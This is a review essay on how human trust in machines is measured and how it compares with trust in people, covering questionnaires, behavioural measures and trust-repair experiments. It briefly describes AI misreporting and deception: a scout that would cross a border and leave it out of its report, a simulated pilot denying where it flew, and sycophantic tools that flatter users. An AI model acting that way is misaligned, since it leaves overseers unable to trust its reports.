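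Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which of 138 words had to do with trust and described trust in their own words. The researchers used their answers to make a list of 96 words. Another 120 people then rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust between people, some trust in automated systems, and some trust in general. Finally, 30 people, ten for each kind of trust, rated how similar 30 of the words were to each other, comparing 435 pairs each. The researchers grouped the words that people found similar and wrote one statement for each of twelve groups.

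Jian and colleagues found that the five words most closely related to trust between people were "trustworthy", "honesty", "loyalty", "reliability" and "integrity". For automated systems they were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity". The analysis also ordered all 30 words similarly for people and automated systems, with a correlation of 0.89. Jian and colleagues concluded that people don't see trust differently in the two kinds of relationship, and that findings about trust between people may apply to automation.

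This is good evidence that the word "trust" has similar associations whether it is applied to people or to machines. It is much weaker evidence that people trust machines for the same reasons that they trust each other, because nobody in the study used a machine. A participant who says that loyalty is closely related to trust in automation may simply know what "trust" means in English, without ever having thought of an autopilot as loyal or cared whether it was.

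Some of the moral meaning was also lost when the researchers turned the words into statements. "The system is reliable" stands for a group of words that included "honesty", "friendship" and "love", and "The system is dependable" stands for "fidelity" and "loyalty". Someone who agrees that an autopilot is reliable is unlikely to be thinking of friendship or love. Other items kept their moral tone, such as "The system has integrity" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about human-robot interaction, point out that the researchers tested words but built the scale from statements, and did not report how they turned the words into statements.

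The reviewers also noticed that the word groups behind the scale seem to match those for trust between people, which would mean that the best-known scale of trust in machines came from judgements about humans. More likely, someone swapped the labels on two diagrams. According to the text of the 1998 report, people who considered machines paired "fidelity" with "loyalty" and put "suspicion" with both "mistrust" and "distrust". The groups behind the scale fit that description, and so does the diagram labelled as trust between people, but the diagram labelled as trust in machines doesn't.

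Jian and colleagues put trust and distrust on a single scale because ratings of the two were almost exact opposites, with correlations of about −0.95. But a person can have both attitudes even if the words are opposites. A pilot may trust a scout's maps and distrust its threat reports, and a middling average would not show this.

Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and said it still needed validation. They suggested making a system worse and checking that people both rate it lower and rely on it less. Researchers used the scale widely anyway. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues later found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that it is skewed toward positive ratings. An average above the midpoint is therefore poor evidence that people trust a system, although comparing two systems on the scale may still be useful if the skew affects both equally.

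### Performance trust and moral trust

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) describes how the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed a questionnaire meant to work for people, robots and even animals. They expected to find two kinds of trust, one in an agent's capacity to do a task and one in its character. But when participants placed 62 words on a line between the two, the ratings fell into four groups. In a follow-up study, people sorted 32 such words into bins labelled "reliable", "capable", "sincere" and "ethical", with a fifth bin for words that fitted none of these. Between 51% and 88% of people agreed on where the top words in each bin belonged.

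Ullman then asked 92 people to sort 41 words and phrases into groups they made up themselves. The list now included "kind" and "looks out for others". About three quarters of the people made at least four groups, though fewer would have been less work. They most often named the groups "competent", "dependable", "moral", "honest" and "caring". The revised questionnaire therefore has five subscales of four items each.

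| | Version 1 (2019), with its items | Version 2 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable: reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Reliable |
| | Capable: capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Competent |
| Moral trust | Sincere: sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Transparent |
| | Ethical: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Ethical |
| | | Benevolent |

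"Transparent" in version 2 means something like "candid". A scout that displays every step of its calculations is transparent in the engineers' sense but would not necessarily score well here.

To check that the items in a subscale belong together, researchers usually calculate Cronbach's alpha. For k items that are scored in the same way and have an average correlation of r with each other, it is

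α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the average correlation between items is 0.5, a questionnaire with four items has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 and one with sixteen has an alpha of 0.94, so a longer questionnaire looks more consistent even if its questions are no better. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) recommends an alpha of at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. If alpha is above 0.95, the items are probably repeating each other. Version 1 reports alphas from 0.79 to 0.92 for its subscales.

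A high alpha doesn't show that a subscale measures what its name suggests. Suppose half the respondents give a machine 0 on every question about kindness because they think machines can't be kind, and the other half give it 4 because they have no idea. The answers would be perfectly consistent but contain no information about how kindly the machine behaves.

It is also unclear whether people use four or five dimensions when they judge a particular agent. Malle and Ullman report that the subscales often correlate above 0.5, and that statistical analyses typically find only two factors, performance and morality. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle tested 798 people in 32 conditions, about 25 in each. They varied the scenario, which of the four qualities the robot's behaviour changed on, and whether the change was for better or worse. Scores on all four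 subscales changed in response, but two dimensions fitted the overall pattern best.

Malle and Ullman reply that two things can be strongly correlated and still be different, as height and weight are. In Ullman's dissertation, information about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence ratings more than its other ratings. The two broad kinds of trust can certainly change separately. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), which used version 2, a robot that playfully tricked people gained in rated competence and lost in trust. The finer distinctions are less well supported, which is a problem for a pilot who wants to know whether people can tell a capable scout from a reliable one.

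The questionnaire shares a weakness with Jian's because its structure also comes largely from how people sorted words. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that a measure developed this way may not work when people deal with actual robots. Malle and Ullman agree that it needs more validation, but say the field has few established standards to validate it against.

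### Questions that don't fit a machine

Respondents can tick "Does Not Fit" instead of giving a rating, so they don't have to rate a machine such as a pump on sincerity. In *MDMT*, the form for version 1, Ullman and Malle (2019) instruct researchers to treat such an answer as missing and average the remaining ratings.

Leaving out "Does Not Fit" answers can be misleading if researchers don't report how many there were. If seven out of ten people choose "Does Not Fit" for every moral item about a machine scout and the other three rate it 6, its moral trust score is 6, the same as for a human scout whom all ten people rated 6. The more informative result for the machine is that most people thought the moral items didn't apply to it.

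People can also mean different things when they reject a question. In *Can you trust your trust measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues let people choose between "not applicable to this robot" and "not applicable to robots in general". People used these options most on the social items. Their answers, even about robots in general, changed when the scenario switched from a robot without a human shape in a fire evacuation to a humanoid that played games. So a "Does Not Fit" answer is weak evidence that someone has a settled view about what machines are.

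The average scores in this study did not differ significantly whether or not people had these options. But two groups can have the same average even if many people in one group would have preferred not to answer.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose a pilot has rated two scouts on the four subscales of version 1.

| | Reliable | Capable | Sincere | Ethical | Performance trust | Moral trust | Overall average |
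|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| System B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

She should send A if she wants photographs of a training range that she can check against the ground. She has reason not to send A on a search along a border, out of radio contact, because she expects it to search well but also to cross the border if that helps and leave the crossing out of its report. She is less worried that B would do this, but a 4 for capability may be too low for a flight that her life depends on, so she may decide to send neither.

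Weighting the average doesn't fully solve the problem. If performance has weight w and morality has weight 1 − w, A scores 6w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 4w, and B scores 4 whatever the weight. A therefore scores higher than B when w is more than 0.5. At 0.9 it scores 5.6, though the pilot still expects it to mislead her. A weighted average lets enough skill make up for a lack of honesty. If she instead requires at least 3 on both kinds of trust, A fails whatever the weight, because it scores 2 on morality. Devitt's model doesn't specify how competence and integrity combine, so the pilot has to choose a rule that suits the mission.

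A third system, with the same performance ratings as A and "Does Not Fit" for every moral item, would average 6, higher than the other two. The form for version 1 gives no instructions for an overall score, and researchers should hesitate to calculate one for this reason.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, makes a similar point about weapons. One system reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but ignores nearby civilians. Another hits fewer vehicles because its safeguards sometimes hold it back. Wood argues that it is a mistake to ask which is more trustworthy on a single scale, and that the answer may depend on the mission, since peacekeepers and an army at war want different things from a drone. One could object that if the task is to hit only lawful targets, restraint is part of doing it reliably. The second system might then perform better too, and the line between performance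 and moral trust would depend on how the task is described.

### Whether the questionnaires agree

Razin and Feigh are more optimistic than most about the state of the field, although they complain that researchers stick to the measures they know or invent new ones, which makes results hard to compare. In their meta-analysis, they selected the most cited and best validated questionnaires about trust in automation and robots and worked out which terms correspond across them. They then combined the statistical models from experiments that had used questionnaires with several factors. They conclude that the evidence is converging on one model of how people think about trust in technology.

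Some of this agreement may come from copying. Jian and colleagues took many of their words from earlier questionnaires, and kept them even when their raters thought them unrelated to trust. Malle and Ullman also drew on existing scales and theories. If several questionnaires include benevolence because they all draw on Mayer, their agreement is little evidence about machines. Copying can't explain everything in the meta-analysis, because the correlations between people's answers to different questions are separate evidence. But those correlations can arise partly because the questions have similar meanings, as when people's ratings of how far they can count on a pump predict how far they say they trust it.

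Questionnaires that converge may still not suit teams. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses the concern that surveys developed for people or for automation may miss what is specific to human-autonomy teams. A measure is sensitive if its score changes when trust does. A scale can be insensitive because its questions are about the wrong thing, such as a scout's honesty when its cameras are failing, or because everyone gave the top rating at the start and cannot go higher. The journal published a corrigendum to the study in the same volume, so anyone using the results should read both.

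### Whom people trust

Even a sensitive questionnaire can mislead if it is unclear whom the questions are about. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, recommend that researchers state whether their questions about trust concern the AI, the other people in the team, the people and the AI together, or the organisation that deploys the AI. The pilot might trust her scout and her fellow pilots but doubt that they work well together. Or she might trust all of them but distrust an air force that keeps postponing repairs. If asked whether she trusts her team, she has to guess which of these judgements to report.

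The recommendation follows an audit of 86 papers, which Shi and colleagues chose from 419 and read in full. In 27 of them, the "team" was one person and one AI, and 14 of these still used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for what they reported. For example, in one paper, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI advice. In another, doctors and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive care teams. Only the second could provide direct evidence about trust among colleagues. Just 20 of the 86 papers made clear who could see the AI's output.

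Shi and colleagues picked the papers to cover a wide range of settings, so these figures don't show how common the problems are in the literature. The papers were also hard to classify. Before the lead researcher settled the disagreements, one pair of coders agreed on how the people were organised in 9 of 16 papers, and another pair in 7 of 15. The four-way division of trust is an argument rather than a result of their counts, but the argument is good and the division is practical. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people gave separate ratings to an academic advisor, the advisor's AI assistant and the two as a team.

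### What people do

Questionnaires depend on people knowing what they think and being willing to say it. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) mentions social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A pilot may say she trusts the new scout, even if she doesn't, because her commander fought to buy it. If she fills in a form after landing, she may also leave out that she lost confidence in the scout halfway through and regained it later. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) therefore considers questionnaire answers alongside what people did during the task.

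Behavioural measures include how often people check a machine's work, override it or follow its advice. Researchers can record these continuously without interrupting anyone. The measures sometimes agree with the trust people report. Hartzler asked people about their trust while they worked, and found that behaviours indicating high trust were more common when people reported high trust. But behaviour can also differ from reported trust. Drone operators who could see the reasons for a recommendation followed it more often, regardless of what they thought of the software.

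In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain why self-report and behavioural measures can't replace each other. In Mayer's model, the belief that someone is trustworthy contributes to trust, which in turn contributes to trusting behaviour. Self-report is the main way to capture the beliefs, while behaviour also depends on risk and circumstances. Physiological measures can't replace either kind, because researchers need some other sign of trust to interpret them. For example, when Bales and colleagues looked for trust in brain activity, they compared that activity with what people reported on a slider.

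A researcher can't tell from a flight log whether a pilot sent her scout because she trusted it or because she had no better option. The researcher could raise the stakes until a doubtful pilot refused to send it, but still wouldn't know what she doubted. She might think the scout's cameras are poor, or that it would cover up its mistakes. That difference matters a great deal in judging whether trust in machines resembles trust in people.

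Better experiments can help show why a person distrusts a machine. A researcher could let the pilot inspect either the scout's original photographs or its flight recorder before she accepts a report. If she chooses the photographs, she probably doubts whether the scout can recognise what it sees. If she chooses the flight recorder, she may suspect that the scout didn't go where it reported going. But she may also suspect a navigation fault, and the researcher would have to ask her which it was.

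## Experiments on how trust in human and machine partners forms, breaks and recovers

To compare trust in people with trust in machines, a researcher can keep a partner's behaviour the same and change only whether participants believe the partner is a person or a machine. If a pilot forgives a partner for missing a missile battery when she thinks the partner is a person, but not when she thinks it is software, her belief must account for the difference. Few experiments do this. In some, the human and machine partners also behave differently, and others have no human partner.

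### Treating computers as people

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested whether findings about how people treat each other still held when a computer replaced one of the people. In a 1996 experiment, 56 participants worked with a computer on a survival problem. The researchers told some of them that their result would depend on the computer's performance as well as their own. These participants thought the computer was more like themselves, rated its information as better, and followed it more than participants who were working only for themselves.

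The idea that people apply social rules to computers became known as "computers are social actors". Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) accept this idea in their review of the psychology, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. The evidence they cite includes a finding that people shift their moral judgements towards those of AI avatars in virtual reality, as they do with a group of people.

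Nass's experiment had no human partner, so it can't show whether a computer influences people as strongly as a person would. Part of the result also has a less social explanation, which is that people whose score depends on a computer have a good reason to pay attention to its recommendations.

In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues reported two experiments in which operators of a simulated industrial process could hand work to a partner, either a person or an automatic system. Operators' trust was related to how they allocated work in the same way for both kinds of partner, but the relationship was weaker when the partner was human.

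The second experiment suggests why. The division of work depended on how trustworthy the operators thought they appeared to their partner when that partner was human, but not when it was automation. A pilot might trust a colleague completely and still keep a dull job for herself because she doesn't want him to think she is lazy, a worry she doesn't have with a machine. A researcher who counted how often she handed over work would then underestimate her trust in the colleague.

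### Conflicting advice

In 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided in mid-air. Automatic systems had told the passenger jet's crew to climb and the cargo plane's crew to descend. But an air traffic controller, apparently unaware of what the cargo plane was doing, told the passenger jet's crew to descend too, and they followed his instruction instead of the system's.

Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, in *In Automation We Trust?*, use the crash to introduce an experiment on what people do when a human and a machine disagree. In 2016 they reported results from 126 undergraduates who chose a route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of past bombings and insurgent activity implicitly supported one of three routes. An intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another. Neither source supported the third.

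Students who thought the task was riskier trusted the officer more, by 0.23 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of perceived risk. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (coefficient −0.25). Pearson and colleagues conclude that people tend to trust other people more when they perceive more risk, and trust automation less when their workload is higher.

The researchers measured risk and workload but didn't vary them, so trust could have affected risk and workload rather than the reverse. For example, a student who distrusted the map may have found the task harder because she felt she had to check it. The workload questionnaire also had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.49, far below the usual minimum. The students rated the officer and the map on different trust scales, so we can't tell from their average scores which they trusted more.

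The result appears to contradict an earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes, who did vary risk and found that their 40 participants relied more on automation when risk was high. But Lyons and Stokes measured reliance, whereas Pearson and colleagues measured trust. Both results could be right if people in danger trust the officer more but still rely on the map.

The two sources also differed in that the map displayed its evidence, while the officer asked the students to take his word. A later experiment with a similar convoy task, *Who's the real expert here?*, varied how expert each adviser was said to be. People were biased towards the human adviser, and the bias reversed only when the gap in expertise was very large. People who prefer the human don't always follow him, though. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues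 gave participants simultaneous advice from a supposed human and an automated aid in an X-ray screening task, and the participants often failed to use either.

### A human pilot presented as software

In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues ran the field's usual drone photography task in 2019 with 44 students in 22 teams. The two students in each team acted as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a synthetic agent, but the pilot was a trained experimenter typing in a restricted vocabulary. Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two sessions, a week or two apart.

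The researchers introduced failures during the missions. Sometimes the shared display broke down, and sometimes the pilot misunderstood a message or did not anticipate what the team needed. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory and deny it. Teams overcame about 65% of the other failures, but only 41% of teams overcame the attack.

After each session, the students answered 25 questions adapted from Mayer's work on trust between people. Their answers to several questions showed more trust in each other than in the pilot.

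| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Synthetic pilot | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| I would let this team member have complete control over my task | 2.30 | 2.91 |
| I wish I had a good way to keep an eye on this team member | 4.18 | 3.30 |
| I would hand over a critical task even if I couldn't monitor it | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| I would give the benefit of the doubt if someone questioned this team member's motives | 3.21 | 3.76 |

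(The paper describes the rating scale in both directions, but its conclusions make sense only if 5 means strong agreement.)

The gap was widest for handing over a critical task without monitoring and narrowest for motives. The students may have doubted the pilot's competence more than its intentions, though one question about motives is weak evidence.

The students may have trusted the pilot less than their human teammate because only the pilot made the scripted mistakes, and they might have rated a human pilot just as low. To test whether believing the pilot was a machine lowered their trust, the experiment would have needed some teams who knew that the pilot was a person.

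Trust in the pilot also fell between the two sessions, from 4.09 to 3.54. McNeese and colleagues suggest that the students formed a poor opinion of the pilot in the first session and kept it in the second. A simpler possible explanation is the cyber-attack minutes before the second questionnaire, in which the pilot flew towards the enemy and denied doing so. Losing trust after that would be reasonable, and would tell us little about how trust in machines usually develops.

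It is also unclear whether trust helped the teams do well. Students in low-performing teams were less willing than those in medium-performing teams to tell the pilot about their own mistakes, but those in high-performing teams didn't differ clearly from either group. McNeese and colleagues sometimes write as if low trust caused poor performance, but they concede that the reverse may be true.

*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* compared different beliefs about the same kind of teammate. In the experiment, 46 teams completed a simulated task and then gave interviews. Every team consisted entirely of people, but in two of the conditions the researchers led participants to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. The themes of the interviews differed depending on what participants believed about their team.

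Every teammate was human, so the limits of real software can't explain the differences. But interviews don't measure how much less people trusted a teammate because they thought it was a machine. The deception also makes the experiments less realistic, because a person posing as an AI can make sense of garbled messages or odd requests that many real systems couldn't interpret. The results therefore show the effect of labelling a teammate as a machine, not the effect of working with a real one, as a pilot has to.

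### Whether people expect machines to be perfect

In an influential 2007 paper, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann argued that people expect machines to perform almost perfectly but know that people make mistakes. People therefore trust a machine more at first, but an error violates their expectations and can leave them trusting it less than they would trust a person who made the same error. Researchers call the expectation of near-perfect performance the perfect automation schema.

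It doesn't require any prejudice against machines. Suppose that an operator gives odds of 19 to 1 that a new partner is sound and not faulty. She thinks that a sound person is right 80% of the time and a sound machine 99% of the time, and that a faulty partner of either kind is right half the time. A mistake then has a probability of 0.5 if the partner is faulty, 0.2 if it is a sound person and 0.01 if it is a sound machine. By Bayes' rule, a single mistake divides the odds of soundness by

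0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for the person, and 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 for the machine.

After the same mistake, the operator's estimate of the chance that the person will be right next time barely changes, from 79% to 77%, but her estimate for the machine falls from 97% to 63%. She now considers the machine less likely to be right than the person, and her reasoning is sound given what she expected.

The numbers are invented, but two predictions follow from the calculation. If people don't expect near-perfection, the effect should mostly disappear. If people do update in this way, trust in the machine should recover quickly, since two correct answers in a row would bring it level with trust in the person again. If trust stays low for much longer than that, something other than this updating is keeping it low.

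Another of Madhavan and Wiegmann's arguments offers one possible explanation. As summarised in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (Hopko and Mehta, 2021), they argue that people trust each other for their integrity and benevolence as well as their ability, but trust a machine mainly for its capability. When a colleague makes a mistake, we may still think she means well and will try harder. If we trust a machine only for its performance, we have no other reason to keep trusting it after an error.

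More recent experiments cast doubt on whether people expect machines to be perfect. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in *Imperfect Automation Schema*, in which people trust an AI less than a human expert from the start and lose trust in both in the same way after a failure. They found this pattern in three online experiments in 2020 and 2021, each with 268 to 281 participants. Participants made ten decisions with advice described as coming from an AI, conventional decision software or an experienced colleague. The advice itself was the same in each case. For half the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for someone with large debts and no job.

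| Task | Trust in experienced colleague (0–100) | Trust in AI | Trust in conventional software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on loan applications | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| Judging simulated X-rays | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Checking chemical containers | 79 | 67 | 67 |

People trusted the colleague most in all three tasks. In the loan and X-ray tasks, where the researchers make the comparison explicit, participants were no more forgiving of the colleague than of the machines. They also estimated afterwards that their adviser had been right 75% to 85% of the time, depending on the task, when the true figure was at least 90%. We would expect higher estimates from people who assume that machines are almost perfect.

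The experiments' evidence on forgiveness is weaker because the researchers excluded participants who followed the wrong recommendation exactly. They couldn't tell whether these participants were inattentive or too trusting. This removed up to 32 people from an experiment, possibly including some of those who trusted their adviser most. The "colleague" was also only a description on a screen, and the participants had known him for about ten minutes.

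How the human colleague is described may explain much of the conflict with older results. In earlier studies the human adviser was usually not an expert. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, therefore presented the adviser in a simulated X-ray task as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and again forgave all three equally. So whether people prefer the machine can depend on which human it is compared with. A pilot, for example, may trust a scout drone more than a recruit but less than a veteran.

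The 2007 argument may still hold for certain errors. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an algorithm falls quickly when people see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. Overlooking a camouflaged launcher is an understandable mistake for a scout, but if the scout reports a parked bus as a missile, the pilot may wonder what else it gets wrong. That reaction could be sensible even if the scout is very accurate overall, because an error no competent person would make suggests that the machine isn't doing the task the way she assumed.

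### Human-like machines

If people forgive humans more easily than machines, they may also more easily forgive machines that resemble humans. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three experiments. Participants tried to detect patterns with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and the advice gradually became less reliable.

Participants trusted the more human-like agents less at first, but lost less of that trust as the agents' advice got worse. De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience, and it was stronger when there was more uncertainty. Trust in the computer started higher and fell further, which fits Madhavan and Wiegmann's account.

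This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people forgive human and machine advisers equally. The results may differ because the advisers failed in different ways. One bad recommendation in ten could be chance, whether a person or a machine makes it, while a long decline gives people time to decide what sort of adviser they have. Expectations may also have changed between the two sets of experiments, as more people came to use AI systems that make obvious mistakes. Researchers could check this by asking participants, before they see any advice, how often they expect the adviser to be right.

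Trust resilience helps only when the failure is an exception. In this experiment the advice was getting worse, and people who went on trusting the human-like agent were slower to adjust to the decline. If the pilot's scout has a failing camera, a friendly face could get her killed by preserving her trust in it.

Evidence that a human-like appearance raises trust in the first place is mixed. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone in a simple game. An AI teammate made recommendations with the same error rates throughout. It appeared as either a man in an army shirt or a machine, and wore one, two or three stars to show its rank, while the participant always had two. People accepted more recommendations from the human-like teammates, and more from those of lower rank.

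The effect of rank is hard to reconcile with the view that people simply carry over their social rules to machines. Gall and Stanton predicted that people would accept more recommendations from high-ranking human-like agents, because a superior's recommendations usually carry more weight in an army, but people accepted fewer. Perhaps civilians recruited through Facebook don't think like soldiers, or perhaps people dislike taking orders from software. The human-like teammates also greeted participants aloud while the machine-like ones were silent, so the effect of appearance wasn't purely visual. In an earlier experiment with the same game, appearance had no significant effect on trust.

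The thesis *Interactions with Pseudo-Sapiens* is consistent with that null result. In its video-based studies, people's trust in an agent seemed to depend more on how it performed than on how human it looked or acted. They also attributed a similar kind of mind to the various agents, however human-like, and saw it as different from a human mind. A designer who wants people to trust a scout for good reasons would probably do better to improve its cameras than to make it look more human.

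### Mistakes and wrongdoing

One dishonest act can end trust between people where one mistake would not. Testing whether this also holds for machines would require an experiment with both kinds of failure and both human and machine partners. McNeese and colleagues included both kinds of failure. Their pilot misunderstood a message, which is a failure of capability, and denied where it was going, so it appeared to be lying. But they didn't report trust separately after each failure, and they never presented the pilot as human.

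The closest comparisons concern unfair bias in hiring. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) reports two experiments, with 170 and 154 participants, that compared support from a person, an automated system and the two together. Some participants received a shortlist made up mostly of men. People generally trusted the fully automated decisions less, but they reacted to the biased shortlist in much the same way regardless of its source.

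Langer (2022) points out that most research on trust in automation comes from settings where accuracy matters most, so it may not apply to decisions with ethical consequences. He and his colleagues had people evaluate twelve shortlists from either a person or an automated system. The shortlists in rounds five to eight were mostly male. Participants initially trusted the automated system less than the person, and the biased shortlists reduced trust in the system less than trust in the person.

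The smaller fall could mean that people hold machines less responsible for unfairness, or that trust in the machine had less room to fall, like the goodwill ratings of a scout that the pilot had already rated at 0. It's also unclear whether a shortlist full of men is a failure of integrity. In a human recruiter it suggests prejudice, but in software it might suggest poor training data, which is closer to a fault in the software's capability or in the people who built it.

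People may even prefer machines when integrity matters most to them personally. In the three online experiments on loans, X-rays and chemicals, participants trusted the human colleague most as an adviser. But when asked who should be allowed to assess them as loan applicants, they preferred both kinds of software to the person, probably because they expected software to be impartial. Even so, their average willingness to be judged by software was below the midpoint of the scale.

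Moral judgements of machines also depend on what the machine is called. Gall and Stanton describe an experiment in which people read about a military strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants blamed a human pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. The researchers suggested that people are more inclined to see a pilot than an AI as part of a chain of command. About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about an "AI agent", but only 51% about an "autonomous drone".

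So a machine may lose trust through wrongdoing only if people think it is capable of acting immorally. That probably varies from one system to another. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint on 20 AI systems in which performance was a stronger indicator of trust than morality for some systems, such as the AI in Google Maps, and morality was stronger for others, such as autonomous killer drones. Drivers have little reason to consider morality when deciding whether to trust a satnav, but it matters more to the pilot if her scout could fire a missile.

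### Apologies, explanations and promises

Research on trust repair between people can be used to make a prediction about machines. In 2004 Peter Kim and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of having filed an incorrect tax return. An apology restored trust better than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of doing it on purpose. This is probably because an accountant can learn the rules, while an admission of cheating is lasting evidence about her character.

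An apology from a machine can also help restore trust, at least after a mistake. When de Visser and colleagues gave all their agents human-like ways of repairing trust, the differences between the computer, avatar and human largely disappeared. Esther Kox and colleagues (2021) tested the components of an apology in a game like a first-person shooter, in which an artificial teammate failed to warn the player of an approaching enemy. Trust recovered significantly only when the teammate expressed regret, and it recovered more if the teammate also explained what had gone wrong.

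This is the wrong way round for the pilot, because an explanation can tell her when to be careful, unlike an expression of regret. A human wingman's regret is some evidence that he will try harder, and admitting fault in front of the squadron is hard for him. But if the scout expresses regret without a change to its software, its next flight will be just as dangerous as the last.

People do seem to notice when a robot keeps making mistakes. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had participants work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and followed each one with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After repeated mistakes, none of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects by then, and denials did worst. It would be more worrying if promises had kept working, since a robot that repeats a mistake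 has broken its promise to do better.

Trust may be harder to repair after an ethical violation. Beau Schelble and colleagues (2022) had 40 teams, each made up of two people and an autonomous teammate, carry out three simulated missions. In some teams, the autonomous teammate acted unethically in each mission and then apologised or denied responsibility. The unethical behaviour reduced trust in both the teammate and the team as a whole, and neither the apology nor the denial restored it. Trust fell even though the teams' scores didn't suffer.

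That last result is some of the better evidence that people care about a machine's integrity in its own right. It differs from Kim's experiment in that denial didn't help the machine as it had helped the accountant. But participants had seen the machine act unethically three times, whereas the accountant faced a single accusation that might have been false. Kim and colleagues also found that denial backfired if evidence of guilt came out later. Such evidence may often exist for machines, because many systems keep logs.

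The hiring experiments suggest that excuses do less to repair trust in machines than in people. Before the ninth shortlist, Langer and his colleagues gave participants an excuse for the earlier bias. It had a weaker effect on trust in the automated system than on trust in the person. But trust in the system had also fallen by less, so there was less to repair. The experiment can't easily separate these two explanations, and researchers who compare trust repair in people and machines would do better to start both at the same level of trust.

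All these experiments count a repair as successful if trust goes back up, but it should go back up only if the fault is gone. Researchers could test this by fixing the fault for half the participants, leaving it in place for the rest, and giving everyone the same apology. A good repair strategy would restore trust only in the machine that had improved. By that standard, a detailed explanation might work better than a moving apology.

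### Advisers that talk like people

Many of these findings come from machines that could barely hold a conversation. The supposed synthetic pilot used a restricted vocabulary, and its teammates had to write to it from templates. Language models can discuss a plan in ordinary language and apologise without a researcher's script. If people lose less trust after errors when a machine has a human-like manner, as de Visser and colleagues found, they may by default lose less trust in language models too, even when the errors justify losing more.

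The recent evidence concerns advice more than teamwork. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint on moral advice in several cultures. People said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, which fits the imperfect automation schema, but they changed their judgements by similar amounts in response to both. Relying on the questionnaires alone would therefore have overstated people's resistance to AI advice.

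Everett and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that people see sycophantic AI tools, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, as more intelligent and more moral. This complicates the old finding that trust falls when a machine makes errors. People have to notice an error before it can lower their trust, and they have little reason to check advice that matches what they already believe. The X-ray and loan experiments avoided this problem by making the bad recommendation obvious.

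An experiment with language-model teammates would need less obvious errors, enough time for people to discover some of them, and participants with more to lose. The students who chose a convoy route received course credit whether or not the imaginary convoy survived. A pilot who had to fly behind her scout might be less impressed by its politeness, or she might be more eager to believe that it was looking after her.

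## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

If the pilot came to believe that her scout was looking after her, many philosophers would say she had misunderstood what kind of thing it is. In their view, she can rely on the scout as she relies on her altimeter, but she can trust only people and perhaps organisations.

1. Someone we trust could betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us.
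2. Only something capable of goodwill or commitment can betray us.
3. Machines are capable of neither goodwill nor commitment.
4. So we can rely on machines, but we can't trust them.

The argument allows that people sometimes trust machines, but it implies that their trust is always misplaced, however well the machine works. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, gives an example of misplaced trust in a person. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification, and her patients probably trusted her. Alemi could have gone to medical school, but if the argument is right, a scout can't become worthy of trust by getting better at scouting. Because the argument is about whether machines are worthy of trust, experiments on how people feel about them can't refute it.

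### Goodwill, stance and commitment

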